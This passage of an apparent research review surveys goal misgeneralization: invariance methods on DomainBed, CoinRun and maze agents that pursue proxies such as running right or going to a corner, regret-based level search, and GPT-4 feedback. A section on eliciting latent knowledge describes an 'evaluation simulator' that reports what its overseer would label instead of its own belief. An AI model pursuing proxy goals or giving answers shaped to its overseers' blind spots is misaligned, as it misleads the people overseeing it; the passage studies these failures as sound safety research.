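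They set up ordinary training as carefully as the competing methods. On the five datasets not derived from MNIST, every method started from ResNet-50, a larger pretrained network than most earlier work had used, and trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. The table shows average accuracy across the seven datasets and accuracy on Colored MNIST, in percent. CORAL trains the network so that the mean and covariance of its features match across environments.

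| Method | Average, tuned on training environments | Average, tuned on test environment | Colored MNIST, tuned on training environments | Colored MNIST, tuned on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

No method improved on ordinary training's average by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the hyperparameters. Their Colored MNIST scores are averages over three held-out environments, so they aren't comparable with the original 66.9 percent. But they show that IRM's advantage depended on using labelled data from the test environment to choose λ. IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points when the researchers could use that data, and did no better than ordinary training when they used only data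 from the training environments.

In the original split, a network that uses only the colour correctly classifies about 85 percent of validation images from the training environments, while one that uses only the digit can correctly classify at most about 75 percent. A developer who picks the network with the best validation score will therefore pick the one that uses colour. Kamath and colleagues note that the original IRM experiment used the test environment to choose its hyperparameters, so somebody still had to know which correlation would break.

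Defenders of invariance methods can object that most of DomainBed doesn't test what these methods are for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is right. Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that ordinary training should do well when people label the images the same way in every environment. This objection is a fair defence of the theory, but it also limits how often the methods will be useful. DomainBed's first release also didn't include REx.

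The ranking is much the same in later results. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives results from DomainBed's official repository for six of the datasets. Ordinary training averages 70.9 percent, IRM 70.6, group DRO 70.1 and CORAL 71.8. The baseline that a new invariance method has to beat has also become stronger. *ERM++* (2023) refines the ordinary training procedure and reports a gain of 15 percent over the DomainBed version when both use vision transformers.

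### Retraining the last layer

Ordinary training may do well because it learns the right features along with the wrong ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a spurious correlation, such as pictures in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. They then retrained only the last layer on a small set in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. This recovered much of the accuracy lost on the worst-performing combination.

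The networks had therefore learned to recognize the birds but had given the background too much weight. Correcting the weights takes much less compute than learning new features and doesn't require a special objective during the main training run. It does require some pictures of waterbirds over land, and somebody who knows that the background is the feature to balance.

Whether the same repair would work on the CoinRun agent depends on what its network represents. Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward. The critic gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The network might represent the coin but give it no weight. In that case, a small set of levels with moved coins could be enough to correct the last layer. Or the network might have learned no useful coin feature,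 because finding the reward in training never required one.

### Why an invariance penalty can't reject "go right"

All of these methods depend on correlations that vary, and the correlation in CoinRun never does. Suppose a researcher divides the 100,000 training levels into environments by difficulty, background or anything else. Every environment contains only levels with the coin at the far right. Consider an ideal policy that seeks the coin and an ideal policy that runs to the right-hand end. Both collect the coin in every level, and both have the lowest achievable loss in every environment. The objectives then compare them as follows:

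- Ordinary training adds up the losses, and the sums are equal.
- Group DRO looks at the largest loss, which is also equal.
- REx adds the variance of the losses. The two lists of losses are identical, so their variances are too.
- IRM asks whether a different final step would do better in any environment. Neither policy leaves room for improvement, so both satisfy the condition, and both have a penalty of zero for any value of λ.

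Inductive bias determines which of the policies the agent learns, just as in ordinary training, and in CoinRun it favours running right. Trained agents are only close to optimal, but this doesn't make the methods work. If two policies give the same outputs in every training situation, no objective calculated from those outputs can distinguish them.

The two-number version of Colored MNIST shows that the correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose colour is 90 percent reliable in both training environments. The predictor 0.8·X₂ then has a loss of 0.18 in each, with zero slope and zero variance, while the digit predictor has a loss of 0.375. Colour therefore does better than the digit on all four objectives. It is an invariant feature in the training data, and nothing there indicates that it is the one that will fail.

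A researcher can't create the missing variation by splitting the same data differently. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random subsets of one dataset follow the same distribution, so the method can't learn anything from comparing them. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can produce environments that differ, but it may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the relation the researcher hoped to find. In CoinRun, no split works because the decisive examples don't exist.

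### Could invariance help with goals?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help an agent identify the true cause of its reward, and so reduce goal misgeneralization. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested a similar idea, treating reinforcement-learning episodes as environments. Both are suggestions for future work. In their experiments, Langosco and colleagues vary the levels but keep an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective.

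A direct test would need environments in which the proxy fails at different rates. For example, the coin could be away from the right-hand end in 1 percent of levels in one environment and 5 percent in another. An invariance method could then detect the difference. But it would have to beat ordinary training, which already improves greatly when 2 percent of the coins are in random places.

A maze experiment in the same paper may leave more room for improvement. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, but it learned to go to the corner instead. They then made the corner a less reliable guide by placing the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around it. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Researchers could apply an invariance method with regions of different sizes as its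 environments, and test whether the agent stops relying on the corner with smaller regions than ordinary training requires.

When developers can't vary the correlation between a wanted and an unwanted trait, they can sometimes describe the unwanted trait separately. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inoculation Adapters* for language models whose training data always show the two traits together. In one case, the data contain reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. The researchers want the model to learn to answer in French without picking up a general tendency to give harmful answers.

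The researchers first train an adapter, a small set of added weights, on other data that show only the harmful tendency. They freeze this adapter and leave it attached while they train a second one on the French advice, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the harmful tendency, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Inoculation prompting instead instructs the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards. In this case, the basic version of the adapter method reduced harmful behaviour more than inoculation prompting did and preserved about as much of the model's French.

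Averaged over nine such cases, the family of adapter methods offered the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, though Riché and colleagues caution that the size of the improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. None of the four comparison techniques was an invariance method. The adapter methods don't need environments in which the correlation differs, but they do need examples of the unwanted trait on its own, so developers have to identify that trait before training starts.

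## What changes when training separates the intended goal from its proxies?

If the training data has no examples that separate the intended goal from a proxy, researchers can create them. They guess which proxy the system may have learned, find situations where pursuing it would lead to different behaviour from pursuing the intended goal, and add those situations to training with correct feedback. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses reward. This remedy, called decorrelation, weakens the link in the training data between achieving the proxy and earning reward.

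### Adding the missing situations by hand

In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in 2 percent of training levels made agents run past it far less often, and that larger shares reduced the rate further. The 2 percent share had this effect even though an otherwise perfect agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2 percent of its training reward, since running right still worked in the other 98 percent of levels.

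Getting agents to stop relying on location was harder in the maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the corner region where the cheese could appear from 1 to 16, and only quite large regions stopped the agents from relying on location. One likely reason is that cheese in a small region is never far from the corner, so an agent loses little by going to the corner first and then looking around. In CoinRun, by contrast, the randomly placed coins could be anywhere the agent could reach.

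Shah and colleagues separated two goals by varying the length of training episodes, without designing any new levels. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps.

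Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on the shortest episodes hardly ever saw a situation where shields were useless. In the longer tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. The agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Longer episodes were enough to prevent the failure because the agents reached monster-free situations by themselves.

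The 25-step agent had received correct feedback throughout training, earning points for apples and never for shields. But its training had not included situations in which preferring shields would lower its score.

Waiting for an agent to reach such situations can be a bad way to train it, because it may do damage before it learns from them. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them remain. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test phase. As it got better at chopping, it cleared the trees in most copies of the environment, got almost no reward for a long period, and only then learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

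Designers also have to know which goal they intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward fits both. Adding red lines or yellow gems to training could separate the two goals, but the designers would first have to decide which goal to reward.

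### Searching for levels with high regret

Each of these repairs depends on somebody suspecting the right proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find distinguishing levels without knowing the proxy in advance. It relies on regret, the gap between the return a policy gets in a level and the best return possible there:

regret of π in level θ = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ).

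Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. Its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner, but high when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, because another policy could have collected it. A program that searches for the levels where the mouse's regret is highest will therefore find mazes with the cheese away from the corner, even though nobody programmed it to look for them. Training on those mazes teaches the mouse to go to the cheese. Its regret there then falls, and the search moves on to other levels where the mouse still does badly.

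Researchers call this regret-based unsupervised environment design, and the program that picks the levels is the adversary. The method aims at a different objective from ordinary reinforcement learning:

- maximum expected value: choose the policy with the highest average return on a fixed mix of training levels;
- minimax expected regret: choose the policy whose expected regret is lowest when the adversary picks the worst possible mix of levels for it.

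### The two theorems in numbers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each objective. The theorems consider a proxy-distinguishing shift, in which the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy rises from α in training to β in deployment. Some proxy-optimal policy falls short on the intended goal by more than C in each of these distinguishing levels. Because real training is imperfect, the theorems allow it to return any policy within a tolerance ε of the best one.

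Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, with α = 0.01, β = 0.9, C = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. Suppose also that a policy pursues the proxy in every level, and that its return is more than 0.8 below the best possible in every distinguishing level. In the other levels it loses nothing, because the best behaviour for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.

- In training, it loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so the policy passes.
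- In deployment, it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The first theorem generalizes this example. Whenever α is no larger than ε, some policy passes expected-value training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and loses more than β × C there. A policy that pursues the intended goal also passes training. The theorem doesn't determine which policy training will produce because it doesn't model inductive bias.

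A larger share of distinguishing levels would exclude this policy. At α = 0.03, it would lose more than 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 in training, which exceeds the tolerance. So the share designers need depends on how imprecise their training is and how much a policy loses by following the proxy in those levels. Even with that share, a policy that fails in only some of the distinguishing levels might stay within the tolerance.

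Under the minimax objective, with the same numbers, the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero if the agent can see the whole level, because a single policy can then in principle be optimal in every level. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has an expected regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix. The proxy-seeking policy can't meet this bound, because the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels and the policy's regret would exceed 0.8.

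This second theorem holds for every value of α, β and C. Its converse also holds, so any policy that stays within the tolerance under every possible mix of levels is an approximate minimax-regret policy. The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the adversary's levels cause up to 0.05 less regret than the worst possible ones, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.07. The guarantee can weaken further when the agent sees only part of a level, since some regret may then be unavoidable.

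A simpler worst-case rule would have the adversary look for levels with the lowest return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and it failed badly because the adversary can pick mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80 percent of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of those from the ordinary generator. The agents did poorly even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no policy could do better, so an adversary that estimates regret accurately would not favor it.

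### What regret-based training achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is reaching the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it is reaching a dish that usually sits in the same square as the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the agent uses up a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests, but the proxy also values collecting keys. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible, but distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

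The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and at 100 percent. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization draws levels from the fixed mix and trains on them.
- Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR, draws from the same mix but first estimates the agent's regret in each level. It keeps up to 4,096 high-regret levels and trains only on those.
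- ACCEL does the same and also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could multiply a distinguishing level once the adversary had found it.

PLR and ACCEL require the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The researchers also ran versions in which an algorithm solved each level exactly, to see what a better estimate would allow.

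| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Misgeneralizes until about 10% of levels are distinguishing | All generalize correctly at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Generalizes correctly from about 1% | Generalize correctly at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Misgeneralizes until about 10% of levels are distinguishing | ACCEL succeeds with exact regret but does worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

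The failures were goal misgeneralization, because the agents that did badly on distinguishing levels had kept their skills. They still performed well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy. The 10 percent thresholds also show that the 2 percent from CoinRun isn't a general rule.

The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret, did well in all three environments whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. When the share was 1 in 100,000, a rough calculation from the training settings suggests that the generator would supply only about 16 distinguishing levels per run in the cheese mazes. ACCEL could work with so few because it copied them. A version whose edits usually turned distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones did worse.

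Regret-based training takes longer because the agent has to play extra levels so the adversary can estimate its regret. In the two cheese environments, a run took about 80 minutes on one processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization. But the extra computing time doesn't explain the advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. It gradually stopped misgeneralizing when distinguishing levels made up 0.1 percent of the training levels. At lower shares, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

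The same environment shows how much inductive bias matters. The agent's input is a stack of grids, and the main experiments marked the dish in six of them and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers marked each in one grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies of the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversary can find levels where the agent goes wrong, whatever the reason for the agent's preference.

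### Where the search fails

All the methods in the main experiments failed when training contained no distinguishing levels, because the adversary had none to select or copy. ACCEL prevented this failure when its edits could move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests. PLR, and ACCEL with estimated regret, also misgeneralized when training contained some distinguishing levels but their share was below a threshold.

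Keys and Chests exposed a weakness in how regret is estimated. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely achieves a high return by luck, so the highest return on record is too low and the agent's regret is underestimated. The adversary then skips the levels that would correct the agent. This affected ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL can edit levels, which let the biased estimates move it further from useful levels.

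Some agents that did well on average still had blind spots. The researchers tested agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions and found that particular agents did badly at some of them. The theorem rules out large blind spots for a true minimax-regret policy, so these agents hadn't learned such a policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the approach will improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare failures. In their experiments, stronger adversaries generally did produce more robust agents, though only in grids of 13 by 13 squares. If they are right, this partly answers the worry that greater capability only makes an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

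### Is this just better data coverage?

Someone who prefers the distribution-shift framing could describe all of these results without mentioning goals. The training data left out moved coins and monster-free fields, and agents did better when researchers added them. The history of regret-based training supports this description, since earlier researchers promoted the method as a way to learn from fewer examples and make agents' capabilities more robust. The proof of the second theorem also supports it, because it never uses the proxy goal. The theorem's guarantee covers any change in the mix of levels, whether the resulting failure would look like a wrong goal or clumsiness.

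A researcher who decides to cover more situations still has to choose which ones. The CoinRun agents had already trained on 100,000 varied levels, and Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agents needed "diversity of a different sort". Asking what else the agent might be pursuing leads the researcher to vary the coin's position. The goal framing helps researchers choose the data, though the repair is still a change in the data.

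Regret search automates part of that choice, but only among levels that the generator or the editing program can produce. If every available level has its coin at the far right, running right has zero regret in all of them, so the adversary can't find a level with regret to train on. The second theorem still holds, but it guarantees good performance only in levels of the same kind. ACCEL could succeed without distinguishing levels in the original mix only because the researchers had written edits that moved the cheese. Someone still has to let the decisive feature vary, though they need not suspect that the agent relies on it.

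The reward also has to be correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions can be wrong in such unusual cases. Suppose a CoinRun designer had rewarded the agent for touching the end wall, assuming the coin would always be there. The mistake would not show in training as long as the coin stayed at the wall. If an adversary then moved the coin, the reward would still favour running right, and an agent that went for the coin would have high regret. Training on the adversary's levels would therefore teach the agent not to go for the coin, even though the designer wanted it to.

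### Using a language model to supply the missing information

Knowing what to vary and having correct feedback when it varies both require information about what the designers intended. A language model may be able to provide some of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on the cheese maze, placing the cheese within corner regions of different sizes. They assumed that the agent could not train directly in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, or that the true reward was unavailable there.

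Researchers trained an agent for 50 million steps, paused, and showed GPT-4 a description of the task and examples of the agent's behaviour. They then asked how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. It also listed possible problems such as larger mazes, moving walls and objects that resemble cheese. The researchers pursued only the cheese's location, so a person still chose the right problem from the list.

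Next they ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 choose between the two runs in each of 1,800 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders because GPT-4 tended to choose whichever run came second. From these comparisons, they trained a reward model to predict which behaviour GPT-4 would choose. The agent then trained for another 25 million steps in its original mazes, with this reward model in place of the original reward.

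The agent trained with the reward model did better on randomly placed cheese than an agent that kept the original reward throughout for seven of the ten region sizes, and about equally well for the other three. The improvement was largest at size 4. There was no improvement at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training. The reward model could penalize an agent for going to an empty corner, but these training mazes never had one, so the penalty never applied. Better feedback can strengthen the signal from situations that separate the goals, but the agent still has to train in some of those situations.

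Nait El Barj and Sautory stress that GPT-4 could supervise a task that it could hardly do. It solved only 5 of 50 mazes, and those 5 needed three moves or fewer, but it judged correctly whether a given path reached the cheese 77 percent of the time. Half of the paths did reach it, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. A few lines of code could have checked the paths perfectly. In this maze, GPT-4 probably helped more by naming the cheese's location as a possible problem. Its judgements would matter more in tasks where nobody can write a simple check, but this experiment didn't include one.

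### When no available training separates the goals

In CoinRun, the agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin wherever the researchers put it. In some other cases, the intended goal and its proxy lead to different behaviour only where the feedback is unreliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* analyses one such case, in which developers try to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts they can't observe.

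One of the paper's examples is a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The intended goal is to give the system's own best judgement. The proxy is to predict the engineer's label, and the paper calls a system that does this an evaluation simulator. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the engineer labels all the training code correctly, but they differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training.

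The developers could try to remove the ambiguity by adding code with subtle bugs. But the engineer would label some of that code as correct, and a system that honestly reported the bug would lose reward. The two options fail in different ways:

- If the developers leave the subtle bugs out, every label is right but no example separates the goals. The paper proves that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may then return an evaluation simulator.
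- If they put the bugs in and the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, the examples separate the goals but reward the wrong one. The paper proves that every agent that does as well as possible on this feedback is then an evaluation simulator.

A regret-maximizing adversary would make the second case worse, because it would look for the code on which an honest system disagrees most with the engineer. This is the wrong-reward problem again, but the developers can't fix it by correcting a line in the reward function, because they don't know the right answers.

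Developers can sometimes extend what they can check. The paper cites the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a better testing tool could reveal some bugs that the engineer had missed, and developers could then use that code for training. They could also plant subtle bugs themselves, so that they would know the right label even if an ordinary reviewer would not. But planted bugs may differ from those that nobody can find, and the system might learn to report only the kinds of bug that somebody could have known about. Each improvement lets developers check more cases, but the ambiguity remains in the cases they still can't check.

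The theorem for perfect feedback assumes that training has no bias among agents that do equally well, but real training methods have inductive biases. If honest answers are easier to learn than a model of the engineer's mistakes, training may produce an honest system anyway. The developers couldn't confirm this from its answers to questions they can check, because an evaluation simulator would give the same answers. They would need a way to predict which goal the training method favours, or evidence from inside the system.

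## Can researchers predict which goal training will produce?

Researchers can't use the goal framing to predict which goal an agent will learn, but Shah and colleagues expect inductive biases to make either the intended goal or the proxy much more likely in practice. Researchers who understood those biases could forecast a failure, and might be able to change the training method to favour the intended goal.

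### Why training might favour a proxy

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but not later. Most real tasks meet both conditions, so which goal the agent learns depends mainly on inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features the network picks up more readily, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

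Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment illustrates the role of density. The agent needs keys to open chests but earns reward only for opening the chests. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already held.

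Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests. But they proposed this after seeing the result, and they did not test it by varying how often the agent came across keys. Collecting every key was also part of the best strategy in training, which might be enough to explain why the agent learned to collect them.

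The yellow-gem maze tests which features an agent learns. The yellow line appeared in random places during training, so the agent could not use location as a proxy. The agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem), which suggested that colour was easier for it to learn than shape.

Research on image classifiers makes a similar distinction. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the answer, from its availability, or whatever makes a network rely on it more than its predictivity justifies. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of which patterns a network learns fastest. In its real-world datasets, networks had learned shortcut labels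 that were less predictive than the correct labels but more available. But the researchers found those shortcuts by inspecting the trained networks' predictions, so the measure explained preferences they already knew about.

### A second look at the yellow gem

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original maze software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the red line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. The agent may often have ignored the line because it couldn't see it.

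They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares that removed this difference. It also cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on 1,000 levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem.

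Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the way computers store colour. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. In the green channel, a green line looks like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on that channel goes to the green line, while one that relies on the red channel goes to the gem. The training task doesn't favour either channel, and changing the random seed can change which one an agent relies on.

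To test this explanation, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and measured whether each preferred a green line or a red one. If the explanation is right, this preference indicates which channel the agent uses and should predict whether it chooses a yellow gem or a red line. The preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in that choice. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well.

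Another result doesn't fit this explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared in only one color channel. They expected the agents to make the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem, but the agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not say why.

In CoinRun, agents trained with different random seeds all failed the same way, but in this maze the seed could change what the agent pursued. A forecast therefore has to give probabilities, and some outcomes are rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained the system five or ten times would probably never see such an agent.

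### Do agents have orderly preferences?

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents learn to reach an object in an 8-by-8 maze. The object is black, red or blue and has one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), which gives 12 possible goals. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns a reward of -0.1. Each training stage has one goal and lasts 3 million steps. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. A larger set of 298 includes agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that brought no reward.

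To measure preferences, Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a training goal, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs.

The agents' choices could have been erratic, since their training had rewarded them for reaching one particular object and not for ranking the others. Brown and Young checked this with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rate players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

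1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

The researchers fitted scores for the objects to an agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs, then used those scores to predict its choices in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. But this doesn't show that anyone could predict those preferences from training, because the scores come from the agent's own choices in other tests.

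Training history did leave clear marks on the preferences:

- **Salience.** Some features gained value more easily than others. The cross shape was the strongest, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest.
- **Persistence.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either.
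- **Inhibition.** When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it would have without the first stage.
- **Order.** When two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. When they shared none, order made little difference.

### Latent policy gradients

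Brown and Young's method, called latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them.

1. **Describe the objects.** A list φ has ten entries, one for each colour and shape, and marks the two features an object has.
2. **Give each object a value.** The value is v = φ · Sw. The ten numbers in w change during simulated training. The matrix S stays fixed, and determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others.
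3. **Turn values into choices.** If a maze contains objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 represents reaching neither.
4. **Simulate a training stage.** Let p = e^(v_g) / (e^(v_g) + 1) be the probability of reaching the goal g when it is the only object. The method adjusts w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
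5. **Simulate the next stage.** This starts from the w that the previous stage produced.

The first term of J rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, which keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain to reach it. The slope of J with respect to w is

(1 − τv_g) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ_g,

which becomes zero when v_g = 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted value of τ is 0.698, so training stops changing w once the goal's value reaches 1.43. The simulated agent then reaches its goal about 81 percent of the time.

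A simplified calculation shows how early goals persist. It assumes that all values start at zero and that training on one feature doesn't affect the others. The fitted model gives learning rates of about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Each stage raises the goal's value to 1.43, with the increase split between the goal's two features in proportion to their learning rates.

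| Simulated training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The first two rows match what Brown and Young observed. Their red-cross agent preferred crosses to red objects, and their red-diamond agent preferred red objects to diamonds. In the third row, red already has a value of 0.81 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only another 0.63. The cross shape therefore gains less than half what it would have gained alone. The second stage doesn't lower the diamond's value. The red diamond ends with a value of about 1.6 and the red cross with 1.4, so the simulated agent would still favour its first goal.

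Psychologists use a similar model, the Rescorla–Wagner model, to explain animal conditioning. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

### How accurate are the predictions?

The method uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for every agent: the entries of S, τ and a starting value for w. Brown and Young chose them to minimize the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, a measure that is zero when the two match exactly. They compared the method with simpler versions in three tests on agents left out of the fitting.

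| Method | Held-out agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The last two columns matter most to a developer because they test predictions about kinds of training missing from the data used for fitting. When fitted only to one-stage agents, the method had about half the error of uniform guessing on two-stage agents. Using the whole training history improved predictions much more than using only the last stage. Including the order of the stages helped little on average, and Brown and Young suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture order effects.

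Brown and Young also report that, in 87.71 percent of pairs, the method identifies the object the agent prefers. This falls to 79.03 percent when they exclude outcomes in which the agent reached neither object. The version that uses only the last stage gets 77.28 and 71.69 percent. These percentages come from the same agents used to fit the method, so they may be too high, but probably not by much, since the error on held-out agents (0.153) was almost the same as on the full dataset (0.151).

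Each agent was trained with only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that training so many similar agents serves much the same purpose as repeating runs. That is reasonable for estimating the average effect of a feature, but single runs can't show how much the result of one particular training plan would vary from seed to seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest the variation could be large.

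### Is there a general rule about colour and shape?

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced agents more than colour did, but the opposite was true in the earlier yellow-gem maze. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias of convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images. But the yellow-gem agents also used convolutional networks, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation.

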